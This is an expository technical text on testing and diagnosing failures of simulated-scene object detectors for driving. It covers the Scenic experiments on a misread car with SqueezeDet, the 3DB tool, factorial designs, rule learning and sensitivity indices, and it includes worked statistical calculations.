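Moving both cars to another part of the map keeps their arrangement but changes nearly everything around them, including the buildings, trees, road surface and lane markings. The road may also slope there, which tilts the camera and changes where the horizon appears, even though the program sets no slope.

The light also changes with position, even at a fixed time of day, because roads run in different directions and the sun may be behind the camera in one place and directly ahead in another. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose a location where the camera faced the rising sun. The detector was wrong on 38.3% of the images from that location, and on 83.4% of new images that met a set of conditions, including a time no later than 8 a.m. Glare from the low sun is a likely cause, but the conditions also covered the weather, one car's heading and another car's colour.

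A new place can also contain objects that the program didn't ask for. *Grand Theft Auto V* sometimes put pedestrians close to the camera when the program contained none, and SqueezeDet often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues couldn't remove the pedestrians or get data about them from the game. In such a simulator, what looks like an effect of global position could come from additional pedestrians. A tester can check for this by looking at the images in which the detector found extra cars.

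Map coordinates can also be misleading when they reflect distance from the camera. In the traffic-island situation, the best predictor of a correct detection was an x coordinate of at least −198.1 for the observed car. The detector was right on 89.4% of the test images that met this condition, compared with 65.3% overall. Because the camera stood still, the condition meant that the car was more than 11 m away. The global-position program from the previous section avoids this problem by moving both cars together. Other features can still vary with the coordinates, for instance if one end of the map has wider roads or more trees.

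If the detector's score changes a lot from place to place, the tester knows that the surroundings matter and can start to separate their effects. Rendering the same places at noon and in the evening changes the light but not the buildings. Choosing only flat roads removes slope as a factor. The tester can also rotate the whole arrangement in one place, which changes the background and the direction of the sun but keeps the same road surface.

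Researchers who move detectors between real cities have less control. In the AI City Challenge of 2026, a competition for traffic-video software, one task gave teams images from a single city and tested their detectors partly on another. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which reached an mAP of 47.53, about twice that of its baseline. According to *Frozen High-Resolution Inference for Cross-City Object Detection* (2026), the hidden test set mixed images from both cities, and the organisers did not disclose statistics for each city. The winning score therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy the detector lost in the new city. The images also came from traffic surveillance cameras, which record vehicles from different angles than a camera on a car.

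Pham and colleagues, whose entry won, also built a version that works entirely on grey images with stronger contrast. It scored 46.63, less than one point below their best. Their task apparently needed little colour information, but the result doesn't show how a detector that has learned to rely on colour would perform without it.

Real driving datasets are also hard to compare because each usually comes with its own cameras. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) found that accuracy fell by 19.6% mAP on average when the camera setup in testing differed from the one in training. For the most robust type of detector, it fell by 7.2%. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) also found large losses between camera setups that viewed identical scenes. In *CoIn3D* (2026), the mAP of a detector trained on the nuScenes dataset dropped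 almost to zero on the Waymo dataset, which the paper attributes to the cameras.

The detectors in these three studies estimate the positions of objects in three dimensions, so they are probably more sensitive to camera placement than detectors that draw two-dimensional boxes. Still, a drop in performance between two real cities may come largely from differences between the cameras, which a simulator can keep the same.

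The evidence on vehicles driving in unfamiliar countries consists mostly of examples. Yoo and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end driving model, on recordings from India and Northern Europe. It misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. They give no error rates, and the Northern European recordings were made in bad weather, so those recordings differ in more than location. Yoo and colleagues also found 647 papers introducing real-world driving datasets, which together cover nearly 50 countries, but most research relies on three datasets from a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

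### Distance, viewing angle, time and weather

Changing the local position moves the observed car within the picture and usually changes its distance from the camera. Its size in the image is inversely proportional to that distance. With the same camera as before, a car 1.9 m wide is about 217 pixels wide at 10 m and 72 pixels wide at 30 m. In the traffic-island images, the detector did worse on near cars than on distant ones, which Kim and colleagues describe as counter-intuitive. Distant cars cover fewer pixels, so one might expect the detector to do worse on them.

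The viewing angle determines which sides of the car are visible and what shape its box has. For a car of width W and length L seen from a distance at an angle θ from directly behind, the visible width is approximately

W cos θ + L sin θ

A car 1.9 m wide and 4.8 m long looks 1.9 m wide from directly behind and about 3.9 m wide at 27°, the angle in the misread image. Its bounding box is about twice as wide at that angle, but its height hardly changes. Varying only the car's heading therefore changes both the visible side of the car and the proportions of its box.

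Changing the time of day moves the shadows and, after dark, adds headlights and street lamps. The largest loss that Mahin and colleagues report occurred at night. They measure the loss as a share of the original score:

drop = (mAP in clear weather − mAP in the new condition) / mAP in clear weather

The drop reached 62.9% at night, which would take a detector from an mAP of 50 to below 19. Mahin and colleagues also divided each detector's average score over the four adverse conditions by its score in clear weather. The lowest result was 0.686, for DETR, a transformer-based detector. They attribute the losses solely to the change in conditions, but their clear-weather and adverse-weather images come from different datasets, with different cameras and locations.

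*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a closer comparison, using day and night images from the same dataset, BDD100K. A detector trained on the daytime images was much less accurate on the night images, so darkness seems to matter even when the dataset stays the same. But traffic also differs at night, which may explain part of the drop.

### 3DB

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), from MIT and Microsoft Research, had already combined many of these axes in one tool for testing vision models on rendered images of objects. The user collects a set of surroundings and three-dimensional models of the objects, then chooses what to vary. Some options, such as rotation and zoom, change the scene before rendering, while others degrade the finished image as a corruption benchmark does. A search policy determines which combinations to render, for instance by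 working through a grid. The user then loads the vision model, and 3DB records the model's output for each image and displays how its accuracy depends on each feature.

Leclerc and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, on objects from 16 classes, such as lemons, hammers and teapots. They first rendered each object in a simple pose on a white background. The classifier recognised every image of the lemon and the baseball, but only 17.5% of the bowl images and 13.4% of the mug images.

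A test of the effect of backgrounds drew on 408 downloaded environments, but the full set of objects was rendered in only 20 of them because using all 408 would have taken too much computing power. Average accuracy in one of the 20, a grey pier, was a fifth of that in another, a factory yard. The environments also lit the objects, so changing the background changed the lighting too, much as a new global position does in a driving scene.

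Leclerc and colleagues then placed the mug in all 408 environments. The classifier was most accurate in front of skies, fields and mountains and least accurate indoors and in cities. This was surprising because mugs are usually indoors, so a classifier that relied on familiar surroundings should have done better there. The researchers suggest that clutter explains the difference. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, which they used as a measure of clutter. Sometimes the classifier named an object that wasn't in the scene. Against a pavement, for example, its second most common answer was "traffic light". However, the classifier had rarely recognised this mug even on a white background, so the pattern may be different for an object that it recognises reliably.

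Changing the surface of an object had a larger effect. The researchers covered eight objects with seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile, giving 56 combinations. On images that the classifier had got right with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%. The classifier's answers usually matched the skin better than the shape, but it most often called a pitcher a vase. Leclerc and colleagues point out that the vases in its training photographs had many surfaces, which may have forced it to learn their shape. Repainting a car in one colour is a much milder change than giving it a zebra's stripes, so we can't use these figures to predict how a car detector would respond to new paint.

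The camera's viewing direction also mattered, more for an irregular object such as a drill than for a ball. The classifier did worse on the mug when the inside of the mug was visible. The researchers suspected this was because mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so they filled the simulated mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier assigned the same label to all the mixtures in only 20.7% of the views, and was most likely to assign the label "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

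These results all come from testing a classifier on small objects, mostly household items. Leclerc and colleagues also recreated some of the simulated scenes with physical objects, but they did not test driving scenes. Their orange example is still useful to a tester who varies one axis at a time. The classifier recognised an orange at twice its normal size in most surroundings but failed in a brightly lit mountain landscape. A tester who averaged over all backgrounds would have missed this failure, and one who used only the mountain landscape would have thought the classifier couldn't recognise an orange of that size anywhere.

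## The Scenic experiment on one misread car

Fremont and colleagues used the misread car to show how a tester can trace one failure to its cause. They wrote nine scenarios that each kept part of the original scene and let the rest vary, and scored SqueezeDet on images from each. They concluded that the network had trouble with cars close to the camera, and that the car's model and the viewing angle contributed to the error. They then retrained the network with extra images of close cars, and its precision on ordinary scenes rose. The score differences behind these conclusions range from large to small enough to be due to chance.

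### The network and its training

SqueezeDet, published in 2017, was a small detector meant to run in real time. According to *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it was 61 times smaller than Faster R-CNN built on the VGG16 network, a well-known detector of the time. A stronger version, SqueezeDet+, detected cars about as accurately as Faster R-CNN.

For an image of 1,242 by 375 pixels, SqueezeDet produces 15,048 candidate boxes and discards nearly all of them. Detectors of this kind usually keep the boxes with the highest confidence and drop any that overlap heavily with a higher-confidence box. A falsely detected car is an extra box that this filtering did not remove. It may cover part of the real car or something in the background, and the precision is the same in both cases.

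The 4,000 training images consisted of 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars. Fremont and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 steps of 20 images each, so it processed each image about 50 times. They resized the game's pictures from 1,920 × 1,200 pixels to 1,248 × 384, the size that SqueezeDet uses. Unless they also cropped the pictures, this made every car look about twice as wide relative to its height. They resized the training and test images in the same way, so any distortion should not affect the comparisons.

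The misread scene came from their earlier tests of this network on general scenes. They don't explain why they picked this failure, so it may not be typical of the network's errors.

### Nine variations and their scores

The original image had a precision of 33.3% and a recall of 100%. The nine scenarios gave these averages, in per cent:

| Row | Round | What varied | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
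| 1 | first | model and colour | 80.3 | 100 |
| 2 | first | background | 50.5 | 99.3 |
| 3 | first | local position and orientation (noise) | 62.8 | 100 |
| 4 | second | position, but staying close | 53.1 | 99.3 |
| 5 | second | any position, same apparent angle | 58.9 | 98.6 |
| 6 | second | any position and angle | 67.5 | 100 |
| 7 | second | background, model and colour | 61.3 | 100 |
| 8 | third | staying close, same apparent angle | 52.4 | 100 |
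| 9 | third | staying close, varying model | 58.6 | 100 |

Fremont and colleagues generated 150 images for each scenario in the first round. They don't give a number for the later rounds, but judging from the recall values, it was probably about the same. One missed car in 150 gives a recall of 99.3%, and two give 98.7%.

Recall hardly changed, so the network nearly always found the real car. The scenarios differ mainly in how many other cars it invented.

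### Why a higher score points to a cause

The scenario with the best score is the most informative about the error. If a feature has nothing to do with the error, changing it leaves the two false detections in place, and the average precision stays at 33.3%. If the error depends on the feature's original value, most other values will remove the false detections, and the average will rise.

An extreme case makes this clearer. Suppose the network invents two cars whenever the real one is a Dominator, as in the original scene, and none otherwise. With 13 equally likely car models, varying the model gives an average precision of

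(12 × 1 + 1 × 1/3) / 13 ≈ 94.9%

Varying the background would leave the Dominator in every image and the precision at 33.3%.

The measured scores lie between these extremes. To interpret them, a tester can estimate the share of images that still contained an error. If every wrong image had two invented cars, like the original, and the network never missed the real one, then

share of wrong images = 1.5 × (1 − precision)

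This gives a share of wrong images of 30% when model and colour varied, 56% with noise and 74% when only the background varied. If every wrong image had one invented car, the shares would be 39%, 74% and 99%. On either assumption, the network was right on most images when the car's model and colour varied, and wrong on most when only the background varied.

All nine scenarios scored higher than the original, but this doesn't mean that every feature helped cause the misreading. The researchers chose the scene because the network failed on it, and some failures are so borderline that almost any change to the image can remove them. Comparing the scenarios with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the original 33.3%.

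The size of the rise also depends on how far a feature varied. The first scenario drew on all 13 models and the full distribution of colours, whereas the noise typically moved each car by about a metre and turned it by about 5°. The noise scenario's lower score could simply reflect this narrower range. However, the scenario that allowed any position and angle reached 67.5%, which is 12.8 points below the score for varying model and colour. This supports the view that the car's appearance mattered more than its placement, at least in this location.

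### The three rounds

After the first round, Fremont and colleagues judged that the car's model and colour were most relevant to the error, its local position and orientation less so, and the background least.

Two of these scenarios combined several changes. Besides the changes named in the table, the noise slightly altered the colour and moved and turned the camera car. The score of 62.8% therefore reflects slight changes in colour and background as well as the observed car's new pose. Even a slight change of colour could have raised the score, given how much it rose when model and colour varied.

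The first scenario has a similar problem because it changed the car's model and colour together, and none of the nine scenarios changed only the colour. The network may have misread the car because of the Dominator's shape, its pale grey paint, or the combination. The researchers include the car model in their final diagnosis but leave out colour, although the first scenario does not separate their effects.

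In the second round, they looked for confirmation. Precision was 50.5% when only the background varied and 61.3% when the car's model and colour varied too, which they took as further evidence that the model and colour mattered. Precision was 58.9% when the car could be anywhere but kept its apparent angle, and 67.5% when the angle also varied, so they concluded that the viewing angle contributed to the error.

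The second round also suggested that closeness might be the important part of local position. When the car was moved but kept close, precision was only 53.1%, so many false detections remained.

The researchers added two scenarios to check the effects of the car's distance and model. Among cars seen from the original angle, precision was 52.4% when the car stayed close and 58.9% when it could be at any distance, which they took as confirmation that closeness mattered. They then compared close cars of the original model (53.1%) with close cars of varying models (58.6%) and concluded that the model had little effect when the car was close. The scores do not add up as they would if each feature acted separately, a sign that the features interact. The next section discusses this interaction.

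Their diagnosis was that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the network's poor performance. A shortage of close cars in the training images would help explain the second of these causes. In the one-car training scenario, the car could be anywhere on the road within 30 metres of the camera. If positions are uniform over open ground, the share of cars at least as close as the misread one, which was 10.4 metres away, is

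(10.4 / 30)² ≈ 12%

The share is probably higher on an actual road, because more of the distant view lies off the road. Still, most cars in those images would have been further away than the misread one.

### How much could be chance

Fremont and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the nine scores, but it is possible to work out how large the sampling error could be. The precision of a single image lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. For the average of 150 images, the standard error is at most

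0.5 / √150 ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

The difference between two such averages has a standard error at most √2 times as large, about 5.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of at most about 11.3 points.

The true margin is probably smaller than this worst case, which would require half the images to score 0 and the other half 1. An image can't score 0 if the network found the real car. If the network always found it and never drew more than two false boxes in an image, every score would lie between 1/3 and 1, so the standard deviation would be at most 1/3 and the margin at most about 7.5 points. A few missed cars or images with more than two false boxes would widen the margin slightly, and images with only one false box would narrow it.

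The main comparisons look like this, assuming 150 images in every scenario:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Above 11.3? | Above 7.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying model and colour (row 1) against background (row 2) | 29.8 | yes | yes |
| Adding noise (row 3) against varying background (row 2) | 12.3 | yes | yes |
| Varying model and colour as well as background (row 7) against background alone (row 2) | 10.8 | no | yes |
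| Any position: any angle (row 6) against same apparent angle (row 5) | 8.6 | no | yes |
| Same apparent angle: any position (row 5) against staying close (row 8) | 6.5 | no | no |
| Staying close: varying model (row 9) against varying position (row 4) | 5.5 | no | no |

There is strong evidence that model and colour matter at the original location, because the difference from the background scenario is far larger than any plausible sampling error. The evidence on viewing angle is weaker but still fairly good. The comparison meant to confirm the role of closeness is doubtful, because its 6.5-point difference is smaller than even the narrower margin of error.

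Another comparison in the table may be better evidence for the effect of closeness. Precision was 53.1% when the car moved but stayed close, and 67.5% when it could take any position and angle. The 14.4-point difference exceeds both margins. However, it is unclear from the close scenario's short label whether the viewing angle varied. If the angle stayed the same, it could account for part of the difference. The researchers also don't say how near a car had to be to count as close.

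Their claim that the model matters little for close cars has a different weakness. The measured difference of 5.5 points has a margin of error of 7.5, so it is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points of precision to a gain of 13. A gain that large would exceed several effects that they treated as important. The experiment was therefore too small to establish that the model matters little.

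The researchers also chose some scenarios and comparisons after seeing earlier scores. Nine scenarios allow 36 pairwise comparisons, and if there were no real differences, about two would exceed an exact 95% margin by chance. This hardly affects a difference of 29.8 points, but it is another reason to be careful with smaller differences.

More images would have settled much of this. In the worst case, achieving a margin of 5.5 points requires about 640 images per scenario. Generating several thousand more would have been practical, since each image took seconds.

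### Retraining as a check

Fremont and colleagues used their diagnosis to change the training set. They replaced 400 of the 1,000 one-car images (10% of the whole training set) and retrained the network. They left the car model random, partly because it had seemed unimportant for close cars and partly to keep the network from overfitting to one vehicle.

One set of replacements showed cars close to the camera. Another showed close cars at a shallow viewing angle, like the misread car. For comparison, they made a set by conventional augmentation, which alters existing pictures. They cropped the misread image by 10 to 20% on each side, flipped it horizontally half the time and blurred it by varying amounts.

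They tested each network on 400 general images, twice as many as in their earlier tests, so that small differences would be easier to see. The scores are again percentages:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original training set) | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Conventional augmentation of the misread image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Close cars | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

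Close cars raised precision by 4.5 points, which means the average share of wrong boxes in an image fell by about a quarter, from 17.1% to 12.6%. Recall fell by 1.1 points, so the network missed slightly more real cars. This trade-off may not always be worthwhile for a driving system, because missing a real car can be more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there.

Conventional augmentation lowered precision by 4.2 points. The researchers suggest that the network overfitted, learning details of the repeated scene that did not help elsewhere. This is plausible, since 400 altered copies of one picture had replaced 400 different scenes. The result supports their decision to generalise from the failure instead of training on copies of it.

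It is less clear how far the retraining confirms the diagnosis. If close cars were a weakness of the original network, training on more of them should reduce its false detections, and precision did rise. But the researchers did not report how the retrained network performed on the misread image or its nine variations. It may have improved on general scenes and still detected three cars in that image. The researchers describe the procedure as finding the root cause and fixing the bug, but these scores are not enough to establish that.

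The experiment would also have benefited from a stronger baseline than conventional augmentation, whose images all come from one scene. For example, the researchers could have replaced 400 images with scenes of distant cars to check whether closeness was responsible for the gain. Close cars appear in more detail, so training on them might improve detection in general, whatever caused the original error.

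The diagnosis was that closeness and a shallow viewing angle both contributed to the error, but retraining on images with both features raised precision by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.5 for close cars at all angles. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of angles caused overfitting. They may be right, but the angle may also have mattered less than they thought. The retraining did not test whether the car model mattered, because the car model varied in both sets.

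A direct test of the diagnosis would generate new scenes that match it and measure how often the original network fails on them. Kim and colleagues later did this with SqueezeDet, and also wrote separate Scenic programs for the conditions that predicted success.

Chance also affects the retraining scores. With 400 test images, the worst-case margin on a difference is about 6.9 points, larger than the 4.5-point gain. The true margin is probably much smaller, partly because all the networks were tested on the same images. The 8.7-point difference between close cars and conventional augmentation exceeds even the worst-case margin.

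That margin doesn't include the randomness of training, which can make two networks trained on the same kind of images perform differently. Fremont and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, but they did repeat the training in a separate experiment on overlapping cars. Over eight runs with different random selections of 5,000 training images, SqueezeDet's precision was 72.9 ± 3.7% on general images and 62.8 ± 6.1% on images of overlapping cars. The 4.5-point gain in this comparison is not much larger than the 3.7-point spread on general images.

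The overlapping-car experiment also provides better evidence that targeted training images can help. The researchers replaced 5% of the training set with images in which one car partly hid another. Precision on overlapping cars rose from 62.8 ± 6.1% to 68.9 ± 3.2%, while precision on general images stayed almost the same, at 73.1%. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the rise is about 2.5 times its standard error. However, the researchers had chosen overlapping cars in advance as an obviously difficult case, so the experiment supports the retraining method but not the diagnosis of the misread car.

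### One network from 2017

The nine scores all come from one trained copy of SqueezeDet. Another copy trained on different images might read the original scene correctly, or fail on it for another reason. This doesn't matter to an engineer who wants to debug a particular network, but it limits what the experiment can show about car detectors in general.

The background is not necessarily the least important feature for newer detectors. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) compared ten vision models on several types of car against different backgrounds. For coupés, the average error score (lower is better) was 17.9 on a snowy street and 27.8 on a highway. The highway was the hardest background for coupés on average, but two of the ten models had their worst coupé scores in the city. A tester with a newer detector would have to repeat the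 variations rather than assume that the car's model and colour matter most.

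## Finding the cause when features interact

Many tests of a simulated system change one feature and hold everything else constant. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) applies this "one factor at a time" method to a traffic simulation and notes that many researchers criticise using it alone because it neglects the combined effects of factors.

Suppose a detector reports two nonexistent cars whenever a grey car stands on asphalt, and makes no other errors. A tester who starts from that failure finds that repainting the car removes the error, and so does moving it onto grass, so both features seem to matter. Another tester starts from a red car on grass. Painting the car grey alone causes no error, and neither does moving it onto asphalt alone, so neither feature seems to matter. The testers reach opposite conclusions because the effect of the colour depends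 on the ground, which statisticians call an interaction.

### Factorial designs

A factorial design measures interactions by testing the features in combination. If a tester can either keep or vary each of two axes, A and B, there are four scenarios, and the interaction is

interaction = (both varied) − (only A varied) − (only B varied) + (neither varied)

The interaction is the effect of varying B when A also varies, minus the effect of varying B when A stays fixed. If the effects of A and B add up, the interaction is zero. For the grey car on asphalt, it is 100 − 100 − 100 + 33.3 = −66.7 points of precision. The value is negative because either change alone removes the error, so making both gains nothing more.

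A factorial design also estimates each axis's average effect more precisely from the same number of images. With 600 images and three axes, a tester who varies one axis at a time could render 150 images for a baseline and 150 for each axis, so each comparison would use 150 images per side. A factorial design would divide the 600 images among eight scenarios of 75. Each axis is changed in half of the scenarios, so its average effect compares 300 images with 300, and the worst-case margin of error falls from 11.3 percentage points to 8.0.

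### The interaction in the Scenic scores

Four of the scenarios that Fremont and colleagues scored on the misread car form a factorial design with two axes. One axis is the car's model and colour together, and the other is the background. The mean precisions, in per cent, are:

| | Original background | Varied background |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and colour | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| Varied model and colour | 80.3 | 61.3 |

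The researchers did not calculate the interaction, but it follows from their published scores:

61.3 − 80.3 − 50.5 + 33.3 = −36.2 points

Varying the background raised precision by 17.2 points when the original car was kept, but lowered it by 19.0 points when the car's model and colour varied too. These effects average −0.9 points, which makes the background seem irrelevant even though it changed the score considerably in both cases. Fremont and colleagues ranked the background as least important. That ranking is correct for single changes to the original scene, but it omits that new backgrounds made cars of other models and colours harder to detect.

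One possible explanation is that the original location was easy for this network. The pale Dominator caused false detections there, but most other cars did not. In other places, a car this close and at this angle may have caused errors whatever its model. Consistent with this, varying the model and colour raised precision by 47.0 points at the original location but by only 10.8 across the map.

The size of the interaction is uncertain. The score of 33.3 comes from a single image, which the researchers chose because the network failed on it. If tiny shifts of the car had already raised the average to 50.5, the interaction would be −19.0, and if they had raised it to 69.5, there would be no interaction. The 19-point fall does not depend on this image, because it compares two averages over many images. It also exceeds the worst-case margin of 11.3 points, assuming the researchers rendered about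 150 images for each scenario.

Precision also can't exceed 100%. If the separate gains had added up, the combined scenario would have scored 97.5%, well above the 83.1% that this network reached on general scenes. Some negative interaction was therefore likely, as with the grey car on asphalt. But the 100% limit could only have made the gain smaller, so it doesn't explain why the score fell.

No scenario varied colour alone. A full design for model, colour and background needs eight scenarios, but the published scores cover only four. The other four would have required another 600 images.

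Backgrounds interact with other features too. *The Power of Light* (2026), a study of rendered training images for industrial object detection, attributes one failure to indirect light that was too weak in front of a cluttered factory background but sufficient in front of simpler ones. Similarly, the classifier in 3DB failed to recognise the orange only when it was a certain size and in a certain landscape.

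Sometimes, however, one feature dominates regardless of the others. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted 20 different generated objects into each street scene. Across all the generated datasets, the detectors' misses were concentrated in the same few scenes, and most scenes produced none. The researchers suspect that the object's location was crucial. But all the inserted objects in a scene stood at the same spot, so the effects of location and surroundings can't be separated.

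### Larger designs and their shortcuts

The number of scenarios grows quickly as a tester varies more features. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors found a stop sign in the CARLA simulator as the ego car approached it at 30 miles per hour. They used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's direction and the sun's height. Combining these with four degrees of obstruction of the sign, from none to high, gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

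For each detector, they drew a heatmap for each of the ten pairs of weather settings. The standard deviation of YOLOv8's predicted probability for the sign, which they treat as a sign of poor performance, increased towards the corner with the densest fog and the sun below the horizon. YOLOv8 therefore does badly when these conditions are combined, but two separate effects that add up would also produce this result. To find an interaction, a tester must compare the corner with the other cells, as in the calculation above. Some interactions follow from the physics. For example, the sun's direction should matter little when the sun is well below the horizon.

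A fractional factorial design saves images by testing only some of the combinations, but it can mistake an interaction for the effect of a single feature. Suppose a tester adds time of day as a third axis to the Scenic design and renders only four of the eight scenarios. The time varies when model, colour and background all vary or all stay fixed, and otherwise it remains at noon. If time has no effect whatsoever, the four scores are the same as before, and its apparent effect is

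(33.3 + 61.3) / 2 − (80.3 + 50.5) / 2 = −18.1 points

This is half the interaction between the other two axes. Statisticians say that the design confounds the two effects.

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, recommends fractional designs that avoid this kind of confounding, but his example uses only eight images for five two-level features. That many images can separate the effects of single features from pairwise interactions for at most four features, and five features need 16 images.

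Sarkar measures the importance of each feature by analysis of variance (ANOVA). He groups the images by the feature's value and calculates

F = variation between the groups / variation within the groups

where the model's loss on each image measures its error. An F near 1 means that the feature makes no visible difference on average. To test the method, he trained a classifier on 30,000 pictures of simple shapes with two planted defects. Each shape appeared only in certain horizontal positions, and the pictures showed only a few orientations. The analysis detected both, but F was 45.9 for orientation and only 2.1 for horizontal position.

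The low value for position is probably due to an interaction between position and shape. The classifier errs when a shape appears where another shape appeared in training, not because any position is difficult in itself. Analyzing each feature separately averages over the shapes and largely hides this error. Sarkar acknowledges that his analysis covers only such average effects, and that cases with strong interactions may require analyzing several features together.

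Adding training pictures chosen to repair the two defects raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of random pictures from the full range raised it to 82.4%, so in this case the diagnosis explained the errors but did not lead to better training data than random selection.

### Learning rules from random variants

Kim and colleagues let many features vary at random and learned rules from the results, so they did not have to choose the combinations in advance. For each of four traffic situations, they generated 950 images for learning the rules and 950 for testing them. They recorded the time, the weather, and each car's model, colour, position and heading. They also calculated features that the simulator did not supply, such as the distance between the camera and the observed car.

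They labelled each output by its F1 score, with the threshold of 0.8:

F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

This threshold is less strict for images with more cars. With four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 6/7, or 0.86, which counts as correct. In the four-car situation, one car was cutting into the camera car's lane and another was coming the other way, slightly over the centre line. Kim and colleagues point out that missing these two could be dangerous, but an image where the detector missed only one of them would not count as a failure.

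They then tried two methods of learning rules. A decision tree splits the images at the feature value that best separates correct from incorrect outputs, then splits each part again. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "after 7:30 and more than 11.3 metres away". The other method, called anchors, starts from one image and looks for a few of its features that are enough to make the same label very likely.

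An anchor search needs labels for many scenes, and rendering them all would be slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the label from the scene features, and searched for anchors in its predictions. A rule found this way describes the forest and may not apply to the detector, so they tested the failure rules on new images.

To do this, they pasted each rule into the original Scenic program. For the car on the traffic island, the changed lines look like this in the syntax of Scenic 3:

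```
otherCar = new Car at spot,
    facing badAngle relative to ego.heading,
    with model CarModel.models['PRANGER']

require (distance to otherCar) >= 5
require (distance to otherCar) <= 8.84
require otherCar.position.x < -200.76
```

The lower limit of 5 metres was already in the original program, whose upper limit was 20 metres. Kim and colleagues rendered 500 new images from each changed program. They chose this number because the failure rate had stabilised by then. The best rule for each situation gave these failure rates, in per cent:

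| Situation | Original program | With the rule | Main conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 34.7 | 87.2 | a Pranger within 8.84 m |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7 | 44.9 | the nearer car within 11.3 m |
| Three cars merging, sun ahead | 38.3 | 83.4 | early morning, one car's heading, another's colour |
| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4 | 57.3 | the models of three cars, and certain colours |

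The 87.2% figure is from the best of four variants of the method; the lowest result was 67.4%. Choosing the best variant slightly exaggerates the result, but with 500 images the margin of error is only about 3 points. Even the worst variant nearly doubled the original failure rate.

A rule can have a high failure rate and still account for only a minority of failures. If the 14 car models were equally common, at most 7% of the original images contained a Pranger, so the rule can explain at most about 18% of the failures in that situation. Kim and colleagues state that the rule covers 69.2% of the feature space, which can't be a share of the images. They also report that the failure rules had very low recall on the test images, in some cases zero.

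The four-car rule is narrower still. Its three specified models and three colour ranges would occur together in fewer than one random scene in 100,000, so the rule is very unlikely to rest on more than one of the 950 training images. It is closer to describing one failure and similar scenes, much like the Scenic variants of the misread car. The new images show that the detector does have difficulty with those similar scenes.

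Rules for correct outputs were easier to learn, since most outputs were correct. Kim and colleagues improved these rules by recording which units in one of the network's layers were active, finding an activation pattern that was common when the detector was right, and learning rules separately for the images with that pattern. This approach produced the most precise rule for correct outputs in all four situations. It was usually less useful for failures, where the best activation patterns fitted at most 27.6% of the incorrect images.

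A rule with several conditions doesn't necessarily show an interaction. Prangers and short distances might each raise the failure rate separately, and their combination would then be worst because the two effects add up. To test this, Kim and colleagues would have needed failure rates for distant Prangers, other cars close to the camera, and other cars at a distance.

### Stand-in features

A learning method can also choose a proxy instead of the real cause. Kim and colleagues note that the success rule for the traffic island included a condition on the car's x coordinate, which was a proxy for distance.

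The failure rule has the same problem. Its condition on the x coordinate places the car less than 8.33 metres east of the camera, which nearly repeats the condition that the car be within 8.84 metres of the camera, so the rule's three conditions describe only two features, the car's model and its distance.

Because the camera never moved, the images could not show whether distance or location caused the errors. Varying the global position would separate the two, since close cars will still cause errors in other places if distance is the cause, while the errors should become less common if location is.

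Kim and colleagues also warn about features that the simulator doesn't report. They suspect that the extra pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto V* spoiled the rules for the junction, where the failure rate rose least. An error caused by a pedestrian receives the same label as any other error, so the learning methods fit it with rules about the time, the weather or the cars. The junction rules for success and failure do have the same time and weather conditions, so those conditions can't distinguish the two.

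The image generator can also make one feature stand in for another. Sarkar compared a generator that controlled each feature independently with one in which an object's style also changed its size. In the second, rough objects became 30% larger and sketchy ones 21% smaller. The F value for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, but the classifier may have been reacting to size. Changing the car model also changes the car's size, so a tester who wants to isolate another aspect of the car should compare car models of similar size.

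### Sensitivity indices

When many axes vary over continuous ranges, a table of separate scenarios becomes impractical. Variance-based sensitivity indices, also known as Sobol indices, divide the variation in the score among the axes and their interactions. Let Y be the detector's score and Xᵢ the value of one axis. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a paper on wireless links for vehicles, uses two indices for each axis:

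Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all axes except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To obtain the first-order index Sᵢ, the tester fixes the axis at one value, averages the score over all the others, and measures how much this average changes from value to value. For the total index Tᵢ, the tester fixes all the other axes and measures how much the score still varies. The total index includes every interaction that involves the axis, so Tᵢ − Sᵢ measures the axis's effect through interactions.

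As a small example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each axis keeps its original value or varies. The variance of the four Scenic scores is then 290.9.

| Axis | Mean precision when original | Mean precision when varied | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and colour | 41.9 | 70.8 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Background | 56.8 | 55.9 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

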